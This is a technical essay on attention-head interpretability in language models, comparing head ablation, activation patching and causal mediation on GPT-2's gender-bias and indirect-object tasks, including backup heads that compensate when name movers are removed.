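In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) show most clearly that the measured effect of removing heads can depend on the test. They removed single heads from three recent models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing heads that put nearly all their attention on the marker at the start of the text had almost no effect. They then removed together the 12.5% of heads that did this most. In Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%, but accuracy on GSM8K, where the model has to write out solutions to school maths problems, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Other models lost less, and Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its GSM8K score. Because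 the single-head tests used only MMLU, we can't tell how much of the drop in Qwen3-4B comes from interactions between heads and how much from heads that individually matter for maths.

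## Gender bias in GPT-2: summed effects against the joint effect

In the pruning experiments, the effects of removing single heads were often a poor guide to the effect of removing many. But in a 2020 study of GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI, Vig and colleagues changed heads one at a time and found that the summed effects on gender bias came within 11.3% of the effect of changing all the heads together. They changed the heads much more gently than by deleting them, which probably explains a good part of the agreement. When they did the same with neurons, the joint effect was 28 times the sum.

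The study applied causal mediation analysis to language models. The treatment was a change to the prompt, and the mediator, the channel through which part of the effect passes, was an attention head.

### Three effects of changing a pronoun

The prompts for studying heads come mainly from Winobias, a set of sentences that test whether a system resolves pronouns by stereotype. One of them reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Vig and colleagues compare two ways of continuing it: "was caring", which makes sense if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming", which makes sense if "she" is the farmer. Their measure of bias is the ratio

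$$y=\frac{p(\text{was screaming})}{p(\text{was caring})},$$

where $p$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the continuation's tokens. They then change "she" to "he". A model that relies on stereotypes will now tend to link the pronoun to the farmer, so the ratio rises.

Let $y(p,a)$ be the ratio when the prompt contains pronoun $p$ and one chosen head uses the attention weights it would have with pronoun $a$. There are four combinations, and the three effects compare them with the original run:

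$$\text{total}=\frac{y(\text{he},\text{he})}{y(\text{she},\text{she})}-1,\qquad
\text{natural direct}=\frac{y(\text{he},\text{she})}{y(\text{she},\text{she})}-1,\qquad
\text{natural indirect}=\frac{y(\text{she},\text{he})}{y(\text{she},\text{she})}-1.$$

The total effect is what happens when the pronoun changes and the head responds as it normally would. For the natural direct effect, the pronoun changes but the head's attention stays as it was. For the natural indirect effect, the prompt still says "she" but the head attends as if it said "he". Suppose the four ratios are these:

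| | Head attends as with "she" | Head attends as with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says "she" | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Prompt says "he" | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The total effect is then 0.65/0.50 − 1 = 0.30, the natural direct effect is 0.20 and the natural indirect effect is 0.10. Vig and colleagues average each effect over prompts. They use the natural indirect effect to measure the effect of a single head. It covers every effect of the head's changed attention on the output, including effects through later layers.

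### How this differs from deleting the head

Vig and colleagues replace only the head's attention weights from the last word of the prompt, so the head still reads from the sentence and writes to the residual stream. Heads never read from later positions, so everything before the pronoun is identical in the two prompts. The altered head therefore reads almost the same material in different proportions. For example, it might put a weight of 0.2 on "nurse" and 0.6 on "farmer" instead of 0.6 and 0.2.

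Deleting a head can give a very different result from measuring its natural indirect effect. A head that always attends to the previous word, whatever the pronoun, has a natural indirect effect of zero because its attention weights are the same in both prompts, but deleting it might damage the model badly. The natural indirect effect measures how much of the pronoun's influence passes through the head's attention weights, not how much worse the model would perform without the head.

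Vig and colleagues did not try to make a model fairer by deleting the heads with the largest effects, but several later papers have. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports that, in two more recent models, removing supposed bias heads never reduced the rate of unfair answers compared with removing ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The same test could find an effect, since it did detect heads whose removal destroyed the models' refusal behaviour. One removal seemed to lower unfairness by 0.127, but 31% of the resulting text was too garbled to classify, and the scoring counted such text as fair.

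### Ten heads out of 144

The part of Winobias that Vig and colleagues mainly used contains 160 usable prompts. For each model, they dropped the prompts with a negative total effect and then the lowest quarter of the rest. This left 87 prompts for GPT-2 small and raised its average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The filter makes sense for studying how bias travels through the model when it is present, but it also inflates the average. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, which can't have learned any stereotypes, still scored about 0.07, probably because discarding the negative effects leaves a positive average even when the effects are pure noise.

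On the filtered prompts, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger natural indirect effects than the rest. Three of the strongest seem to have different functions. One attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical person, the second to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person in the sentence.

To find out how many heads it takes to reproduce the effect of changing all 144, one has to decide which to change first. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the conference version of the study, use two methods:

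- *Top-k selection* measures each head alone and takes the *k* heads with the largest effects.
- *Greedy selection* starts with the head that has the largest effect. It then measures every remaining head again with the chosen one already changed, adds whichever raises the joint effect most, and repeats.

Choosing 10 heads out of 144 takes 144 measurements with top-k and 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 with greedy selection.

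If effects add, top-k and greedy selection choose the same heads, because a head's contribution doesn't depend on which others have already changed. Their choices can differ when heads interact. Suppose heads A, B and C have single effects of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, and B only repeats what A does, so changing both A and B gives 0.05. Top-k selection with *k* = 2 takes A and B, for a joint effect of 0.05. Greedy selection takes A and then C, because B now adds nothing, for a joint effect of 0.08. However, if two heads have no effect alone but a large effect together, greedy selection will pass over both as long as any other head offers a small gain.

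Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible result if adding a head never lowers the joint effect and each head adds less as the group grows. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here.

With greedy selection, 10 heads in GPT-2 small were enough to match the effect of changing all 144. The first six selected came from layers 4 and 5 (of 12, counting from 0). In the other models tested this way, 6% to 8% of the heads were enough. Many of the other 134 heads in GPT-2 small lower the joint effect when they are added, and others raise it. The ten heads match the full effect partly because these contributions roughly cancel.

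### Adding up heads and adding up neurons

To test whether the effects of heads add up, Vig and colleagues changed every head's attention at once and compared this joint effect with the sum of the heads' individual natural indirect effects. On Winobias, the difference was between 0.7% and 11.3% of the joint effect across five sizes of GPT-2. They concluded that heads work mostly independently of one another.

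The summed effects agree with the joint effect, but both are totals. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and if some pairs have positive interactions and others negative ones, the interactions can add up to nearly zero.

They also ran the test on neurons, by which they mean the individual numbers in the model's vector at one word. The prompts were 2,873 short ones such as "The nurse said that", and the change was from "nurse" to "man". For this prompt, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" the ratio is 13.1, so the total effect is about 93. Changing all the neurons at that word amounts to changing the word itself, so the joint effect equals the total effect by definition. The sum of the single effects was nowhere near it:

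| Model | Sum of single-neuron effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues call the neurons synergistic, meaning that they amplify one another. Some of this synergy may come from measuring bias as a ratio. Suppose 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.05. Their single effects of 0.05 sum to 5, but the joint effect is 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130. On a logarithmic scale, the single effects would sum exactly to the joint effect.

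Under the same rule, effects are nearly additive when the joint effect is small. If ten heads each multiply the ratio by 1.0226, the single effects sum to 0.226 and the joint effect is 0.25, so the sum is about 10% too low. Heads and neurons could therefore follow the same rule even though heads look additive and neurons look strongly synergistic, because changing "nurse" to "man" moves the ratio much further than changing "she" to "he".

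It is hard to say how much of the gap this accounts for. Taking logarithms of the published averages wouldn't give the answer, because those averages combine very different prompts. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 129 for professions with a female stereotype and 15 for those with a male one.

### When the direct and indirect effects add up to the total

Vig and colleagues also found that the natural direct and natural indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. This additivity is between a head (or all the heads together) and everything else that changes with the pronoun, whereas the earlier test compared heads with one another.

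In a linear model the two effects always add up to the total. In GPT-2 they do so if a further condition holds for every prompt:

$$y(\text{he},\text{he})-y(\text{he},\text{she})=y(\text{she},\text{he})-y(\text{she},\text{she}).$$

The left side is what changing the head's attention does to the ratio when the prompt says "he", and the right side is what it does when the prompt says "she". Statisticians call this a no-interaction condition. To see why it is enough, split the total change in two:

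$$y(\text{he},\text{he})-y(\text{she},\text{she})=\big[y(\text{he},\text{he})-y(\text{he},\text{she})\big]+\big[y(\text{he},\text{she})-y(\text{she},\text{she})\big].$$

The last bracket, divided by $y(\text{she},\text{she})$, is the natural direct effect. The condition lets us replace the other bracket with $y(\text{she},\text{he})-y(\text{she},\text{she})$, which after the same division is the natural indirect effect. In the table of four ratios, both sides of the condition are 0.05, and the direct effect of 0.20 and the indirect effect of 0.10 sum to the total effect of 0.30. If the bottom right ratio were 0.70, the total effect would be 0.40, but the direct and indirect effects would still sum to 0.30.

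For a single head, the sum can look accurate even when the condition fails badly, because most heads have small natural indirect effects and an error as large as the head's whole effect might hardly show next to the total. Vig and colleagues were therefore right to check the condition itself. They computed both sides of it for every head on every Winobias prompt, divided them by the original ratio, and fitted a straight line. The slope was 1.04 and the intercept 0.00, so the two sides agree closely on average. The line accounted for 78% of the variance, so they still disagree a fair amount for particular heads on particular prompts.

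*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports a related check on a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues' work. It ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of a swap in the original prompt, and again by the effect of the reverse swap in the changed prompt. The two rankings would be the same if the condition held exactly, but their rank correlation was only 0.603. Some of the disagreement may come from reshuffling among the many heads whose effects are close to zero, since a rank correlation gives every head equal weight.

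### Why one pronoun makes a difference

The condition nearly holds on Winobias, most likely because the prompts in each pair are so similar. They differ only in the last word, and the two words have much the same grammatical role, so the activations change only a little. The layers that process the heads' outputs are almost linear over small enough changes, just as a smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* can therefore prove an upper bound on this kind of interaction that shrinks as the activations change less.

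When two changes are small, halving both roughly halves each one's effect but cuts the interaction between them to about a quarter. Deleting a head is usually a much bigger change than redirecting its attention, so near-additivity in this experiment is weak evidence that the effects of deleting the same heads would also be nearly additive.

### Pairs of heads

Sums over all the heads can hide interactions that cancel, so looking at pairs is useful. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested pairs on the same task in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*. They took the 36 heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 of GPT-2 small, swapped the attention weights of two heads at a time on the unfiltered Winobias prompts, and measured the interaction. They describe such pairs as having "a pronounced non-linear" impact, and argue that researchers should trace several components together.

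The interactions ranged from −0.0004 to 0.0048. Changing the pronoun has a total effect of 0.115 on the unfiltered prompts, so the largest interaction is about 4% of the total effect and the most negative is about 0.3%. These interactions are hardly pronounced, and in their appendix Yan and colleagues themselves call the non-linearity of MLP neurons surprising "unlike attention heads". But an interaction of 0.0048 is larger relative to the effect of a single head. Even on the filtered prompts, the strongest heads in GPT-2 small have effects of only a few hundredths, so an interaction of this size could change a head's apparent importance by a tenth or more.

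Small interactions can also accumulate. If the joint effect of all 144 heads is 0.1 and the total interaction is 11.3% of it, the average over the 10,296 pairs is about one millionth per pair. Either most pairs interact far less than the most extreme ones here, or the interactions cancel each other and those of larger groups. Yan and colleagues may have missed the pairs that matter most, because the layers they chose don't include 4 and 5, where the greedy search found its first six heads.

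For whole MLP layers, the word "pronounced" is fair. Yan and colleagues changed pairs of GPT-2 small's 12 MLP layers on the nurse-to-man prompts, and the interactions ranged from −36.84 to 10.93. The total effect there is 112.3, so the extremes are 33% and 10% of it. The ratio scale may again account for some of this. If one layer multiplies the ratio by $r_1$ and another by $r_2$, the interaction is

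$$(r_1r_2-1)-(r_1-1)-(r_2-1)=(r_1-1)(r_2-1),$$

which is positive whenever both layers push the ratio in the same direction. Multiplication alone could thus produce the positive values. A value of −36.84 requires something else, such as two layers that do overlapping work, or one layer that counteracts a large effect of the other.

Yan and colleagues' comparison of top-k and greedy selection is another way to look for interactions among heads. If effects add, no group of heads can have a larger joint effect than the top-k group of the same size. With 40% of the heads, greedy selection reached 0.120 against 0.114 for top-k in GPT-2 small, and 0.420 against 0.388 in GPT-2 medium. These gaps of 5% and 8% are again modest. On GPT-2 medium, greedy selection took almost 17 hours and top-k took 8 minutes.

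In the newer model Llama-3.2-1B, by contrast, top-k reached 0.415 with 40% of the heads, while a search that scores heads together found a group of the same size that reached 2.747. These prompts also differ by only one pronoun, so similar prompts don't guarantee that heads' effects will add up in every model. However, the ratio has no upper limit, so a few extreme prompts among the 160 could account for much of the difference.

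## Indirect objects in GPT-2 small: heads that take over when others are removed

In the gender-bias study, the researchers only redirected the heads' attention, and the effects were nearly additive. Removing heads gives a different result, even in the same small model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete a certain kind of sentence. When the researchers removed the three heads that contribute most to the answer, the model still answered almost as well, because other heads compensated.

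### The task and its 26 heads

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence patterns with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

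One way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 heads do roughly this. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. It has seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
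| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal by another route: at the second "John", they attend to "went", using what the previous-token heads wrote there |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, read this signal from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
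| Name movers | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the logit of "Mary" mainly when the name movers are gone |

The evidence for the name movers is good. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the right name. In more than 95% of cases, a name they attend to is among the five tokens they promote most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The account also predicts that the model will make mistakes if the prompt mentions Mary a second time, as in an extra sentence like "Mary had a good day", because ruling out repeated names no longer identifies her as the answer. With such prompts, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. It is less clear why a model should have negative name movers. Wang and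 colleagues speculate that they keep it from being too confident when it is wrong.

### How the backups came to light

Because every group has several heads that do similar work, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed the three they had found all at once, replacing each head's output with its mean over prompts with the same sentence pattern but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Beth gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

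Wang and colleagues then measured the direct effect of every remaining head with the name movers removed. Some heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers also pushed less against the right answer, and one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0), now pushed towards it. Among the heads not in another group, they kept the eight whose direct effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

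The eight backup heads do not all behave the same way. Four attend and write much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One tends to copy the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model has backups because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so favors models that can work without them.

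### Removing three, eight and eleven heads

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of removing these heads one at a time and together. They removed each head by replacing its output with zero. Their prompts all follow one sentence pattern, which is probably why the intact model's logit difference is 2.57 here and not 3.56.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
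|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

The effects of removing heads nearly add up within each group, so testing additivity on the name movers alone, or on the backups alone, would not reveal the interaction between the groups. Removing the backups causes a drop of 0.30 when the name movers are present, but 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 when they are not.

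Gong and colleagues found that the effect of removing a random set of eleven heads together was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. This is a weak test of whether effects add up, though, because most heads have little effect on this task and so have little opportunity to interact.

Gong and colleagues also recorded how much each group writes directly towards "Mary" and away from "John". In the intact model, the name movers contribute 2.52, the backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads −0.77. With the name movers removed, the backups contribute 1.68 and the other heads +0.39. So of the 2.52 that the model lost, the backups made up 1.11 and the other heads 1.17. Slightly more than half of the recovery therefore came from outside the eight backups, which they credit with the rescue. The two negative name movers are among the 133 and probably supplied much of that share by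 writing less strongly against the right answer. The other heads' contribution also helps to explain why removing all eleven name movers and backups still leaves about half of the original logit difference.

### When either of two causes would be enough

Philosophers have long known about this kind of problem. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) points out that removing a component and looking for a change applies the philosopher David Lewis's theory of causation. On this theory, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause.

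Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would be enough to shatter it. If either rock were taken away, the bottle would still shatter, so the shattering depends on neither rock alone. Yet it would be strange to say that neither caused it. This is called overdetermination, and the earlier example of two heads with a capped output, $\min(a+b,\,2)$, is a case of it.

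Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption, which differs slightly from overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, the name movers write the answer, and the backups would write it if the name movers did not. With preemption, a researcher who has found the active heads can remove them and see which others begin to matter. With overdetermination, removing any single head has no effect, so the researcher has to search over sets of heads.

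It is not clear how often real models require that harder search. Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add, so each has a measurable effect. But preemption can hide the active cause as well as the idle one. Measured by removal alone, the three name movers contribute 0.28, although they write 2.52. Wang and colleagues found them by measuring direct effects, which exclude the response of later heads.

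### Searching with the name movers gone

Gong and colleagues turned the idea of removing the known heads first into a general method, conditional co-ablation. For the name movers it works like this:

1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all the tokens in its vocabulary.
2. Remove one candidate head and record how the logits change.
3. Put the candidate back, remove the three name movers together, and record the logits as a new baseline.
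4. Remove the candidate as well and record the change from the new baseline.
5. Compute the size of both changes, and rank the candidates by how much larger the second is than the first.

If $v_u$ is the change in the logits from removing head $u$ in the intact model, and $v_{u\mid S}$ is the change when the set $S$ of name movers is already gone, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u)=\mathcal{E}(v_{u\mid S})-\mathcal{E}(v_u),\qquad \mathcal{E}(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2\Big].$$

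Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by these probabilities, so $\mathcal{E}$ is a variance. It is zero when all logits shift by the same amount, as it should be, since such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. The researcher does not need to know the right answer to compute the score, but has to specify which heads belong in $S$.

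For each token's logit, $v_{u\mid S}-v_u$ is exactly the interaction between the candidate and the group of name movers. It includes the candidate's interactions with each name mover and with two or three of them at once. Gong and colleagues also tried summing only the interactions between pairs of heads. This took twice as many runs and found the backups almost as well, so the pairwise interactions seem to contain most of the information.

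They judged the ranking by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup from the list of eight ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head when the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
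| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the two states. The difference between the same gradient-based score with and without the name movers reaches an AUC of 0.938. Even with an AUC of 0.941, about eight other heads rank above a typical backup, and only four of the eight backups are among the top eight heads.

Gong and colleagues provide strong evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any damage of similar size. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the logit difference, and in overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC averaged 0.40 on new prompts, below chance. Removing unrelated heads along with the name movers also made the ranking worse, with the AUC falling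 from 0.92 with one extra head to 0.74 with four.

The test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. Three are also on the original list. The AUC for identifying these five heads was 0.983 using growth, compared with 0.444 using removal from the intact model.

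The tests on other models are less convincing. No other model has a list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues used text that repeats a random sequence of tokens. They removed the four strongest induction heads of each model together with ten more heads chosen by growth. In all eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, this did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same four heads with ten random ones. But in three of the eight, choosing the ten heads with the largest single effects in the intact model did even more damage. On average across model families, the best gradient-based score from the intact model also did slightly better than growth (6.9 times the random damage against 6.7). So growth identifies heads that matter, but on this task it has no clear advantage over scores computed from the intact model alone.

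### Can the intact model reveal a backup?

Gong and colleagues argue that some backups are impossible to find from the intact model, and they prove it with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are gone. A backup $b$ has activation $a_b=1$, which becomes 0 if we remove it. The model's logits are

$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\big[q+(1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

where $w$ is the push towards the right answer. In the intact model $q=1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Removing the backup changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to its activation is zero. Now take a useless head $n$ that also has activation 1 but does not appear in the formula. Its removal effect and derivative are zero too. Any score that depends only on a head's activation, derivative and single-removal effect must rate the two heads equally. Once the name movers are gone, $q=0$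 and the bracket equals $a_b$. Removing the backup now deletes the whole of $w$, while removing the useless head still does nothing.

The proof is correct, but it covers only a perfectly dormant backup and only those three kinds of information. GPT-2's backups aren't perfectly dormant, since they already contribute 0.57. They can also be identified by where they attend. At the last word, they put 19% of their attention on the right name on average, compared with 3% for other heads. Ranking heads by this number alone, without removing any heads, gives an AUC of 0.96. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gives 0.93.

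These backups could be found in the intact model from their attention, but not from their effects on its output. The attention ranking works only if one already knows what a name mover does, so in a circuit that nobody understands yet, removing the known heads first may still be the easier way to find backups.

### Do the backups switch on?

The backup heads contribute some output even when the name movers are intact, so "dormant" does not describe them exactly. Gong and colleagues measured how much of the backups' contribution is a response to losing the name movers. With the name movers removed, they prevented the backups from responding by holding their outputs at the values from the intact run. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the backups altogether, again with the name movers gone, lowers it by 1.02. A little over half of the backups' contribution is therefore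 a response to the loss, and the rest is output they produce anyway.

Ahmad and colleagues think that a compensating component already opposes the signal in the intact model, in proportion to the signal's strength, and that removing the signal removes this opposition. They doubt that such components switch on at all. Their intervention could reach ten heads in this circuit, and seven of them behaved as they describe.

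Gong and colleagues' measurements fit a proportional response well. When they scaled the name movers' output down to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, the backups' output grew to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150 times its normal size. These steps are almost equal, whereas a switch would have produced a jump. But the idea that compensating heads oppose the signal in the intact model fits the negative name movers better than the backups, which on balance help.

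The effects of removing two heads can interact even in a linear model, if one head responds in proportion to the other's output. Suppose a name mover writes 3 and a backup writes 2 minus half of what the name mover writes, so 0.5. The output is their sum, 3.5. Removing the name mover leaves 2, an effect of 1.5. Removing the backup leaves 3, an effect of 0.5. Removing both leaves 0, an effect of 3.5, while the single effects sum to 2. The interaction is +1.5 because the backup writes 1.5 more when only the name mover is removed, and it can't make up for that loss when it is removed too.

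### Backups that barely change

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examines each of the eight backups and finds that several hardly respond when the name movers are removed. The experiment used 1,000 prompts and removed each head by replacing its output with its output on a matched prompt with three unrelated names. The table shows how much removing each backup changes the logit difference, with the three name movers present and with all three removed.

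| Backup | Description by Wang and colleagues | Effect with name movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John", writes negatively | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.11 |
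| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.2 | Prefers the first "John" | −0.36 | +0.24 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, and so seem the most natural substitutes, change by 0.02 or less. Head 9.7 changes by only 0.03. Among the backups, 11.2 changes most; it normally harms the answer but begins to help. This agrees with an earlier experiment in which Wang and colleagues kept only their circuit and removed heads from it in turn. Removing 11.2 after the name movers and four other backups lowered the circuit's score by 0.42, more than they found for any other backup. Head 10.7, the negative name mover, changes even more, from −1.25 to +0.27. This change of 1.52 is larger than those of the eight backups combined, which again suggests that much of the recovery comes from heads opposing the answer less.

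A head can be on the list of backups without responding, partly because of how Wang and colleagues drew up the list. They required a direct effect above 2% once the name movers were gone, but not that the effect had grown, so a head with an effect of about 0.1 both before and after could qualify. They also measured direct effects, whereas *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measures total effects. If 10.10 writes more towards "Mary" but heads in layer 11 cancel the increase, its direct effect grows but its total effect does not.

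The disagreement with Gong and colleagues is harder to explain by the choice of replacement value. Their main results use zero as the replacement, but the AUC was 0.974 with mean values and 0.961 with outputs from other prompts. None of these is quite the same as using outputs from a matched prompt with three names, so the choice could still matter for particular heads.

What they measured probably matters more. Growth covers changes to the probabilities of all tokens, while the table covers only the difference between two names. Gong and colleagues report that for each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect, as their score measures it, lies along that difference. A head's effect on the output could therefore grow while its effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John" stays the same. Its effect on that choice could also change without growing. On the logit difference alone, 11.2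 goes from −0.36 to +0.24, so its effect is smaller in size but favors the other name.

A high AUC also doesn't require every backup to grow much, because most other heads hardly grow at all and even slight growth puts a head near the top of the ranking. The results for head 10.6 are consistent across the studies. Its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 in Gong and colleagues' measurements, and its total effect also rises in the table. To find out whether 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 are backups in any sense beyond resembling name movers, one would have to measure their direct effects, total effects and growth scores under the same replacement value.

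## The same task: taking a head out compared with putting it back

The name movers write the answer, but removing them hurts the model's performance only a little, because later heads compensate. In the reverse experiment, a researcher starts from a prompt that gives the model no way to find the answer, puts back what a single head wrote on the original prompt, and measures how much of the answer returns. If effects always added up, taking a head out and putting it back would give the same number. On the indirect-object task the two numbers are often far apart, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the gap is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

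### Four runs of the model

Each measurement uses the usual clean prompt, with "Mary" as the answer, and a matched corrupted prompt with three unrelated names. The output $Y$ is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", even on the corrupted prompt, where neither name appears.

We can run the model on either prompt, and we can give one head the output it had on either prompt. Let $Y(r,h)$ be the result, where $r$ is 1 if the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt and 0 if it runs on the corrupted one, and $h$ is 1 or 0 in the same way for the head. The four runs give two effects:

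$$\text{removal}=Y(1,1)-Y(1,0),\qquad \text{restoration}=Y(0,1)-Y(0,0).$$

The removal effect is the usual single-head effect, measured by replacing the head's output with its value on a counterfactual input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call removal noising and restoration denoising. They say that removal tests whether the head's output is necessary to keep the behaviour, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

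Subtracting one effect from the other gives

$$\text{removal}-\text{restoration}=Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0).$$

The right-hand side, called the mediated interaction, is the amount by which the head's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. So in any model, the removal effect equals the restoration effect plus the mediated interaction. The formula comes from medical statistics. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term expression for one of the four parts in VanderWeele's decomposition of a treatment's total effect. Vig and colleagues' no-interaction condition amounts to assuming that the mediated interaction is zero.

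Restoring name mover head 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.294. The mediated interaction for this head is therefore 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281.

We can also work out all four runs. Giving all 144 heads their corrupted outputs at once lowers the logit difference by 3.68. Only heads move information between positions, and both prompts end in the same word, so the final position then holds exactly what it would hold on the corrupted prompt. The full distance between the two prompts is therefore also 3.68. Counting from the corrupted run, the values for head 9.9 are:

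| | Head 9.9 corrupted | Head 9.9 clean |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model corrupted | 0 | 2.58 |
| Rest of the model clean | 3.39 | 3.68 |

Putting back head 9.9 alone recovers 70% of the difference, and putting back everything else recovers 92%. This resembles the earlier example of two heads with a capped output, where either head could reach the cap alone.

The sign convention for the mediated interaction is the reverse of the one used so far for interactions between removed parts. Suppose we treat the rest of the model as a second head. Removing 9.9 causes a drop of 0.29, removing the rest causes a drop of 3.68 − 2.58 = 1.10, and removing both causes a drop of 3.68. This exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 2.29, which matches the 2.28 above apart from rounding. So two parts that can stand in for each other have a positive interaction but a negative mediated interaction.

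### Which heads each measure ranks too low

The table shows some heads from each group, with their rank among all 144 heads in brackets. Rank 1 is the most helpful head.

| Head | Group | Restoration | Removal | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.82 (3) | +0.38 (10) | −0.44 |
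| 10.10 | Backup | +0.48 (4) | +0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 (63) | +0.54 (5) | +0.54 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.00 (62) | +0.45 (7) | +0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

Removal underrates the heads that write the answer. Head 9.6 is the most striking case, ranking second by restoration but third from last by removal. The model does better without it, at least while every other head is in place. The four backups that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by restoration, and between 15th and 128th by removal.

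Restoration, in turn, misses the heads that the name movers depend on. All nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads rank in the top 26 by removal, but only head 5.5 does by restoration. The corrupted prompt repeats no name and doesn't contain "Mary" for the name movers to copy, so restoring these heads' signal about which name to avoid could hardly raise the logit of "Mary". Restoring a name mover's output can raise it because that output already contains the name.

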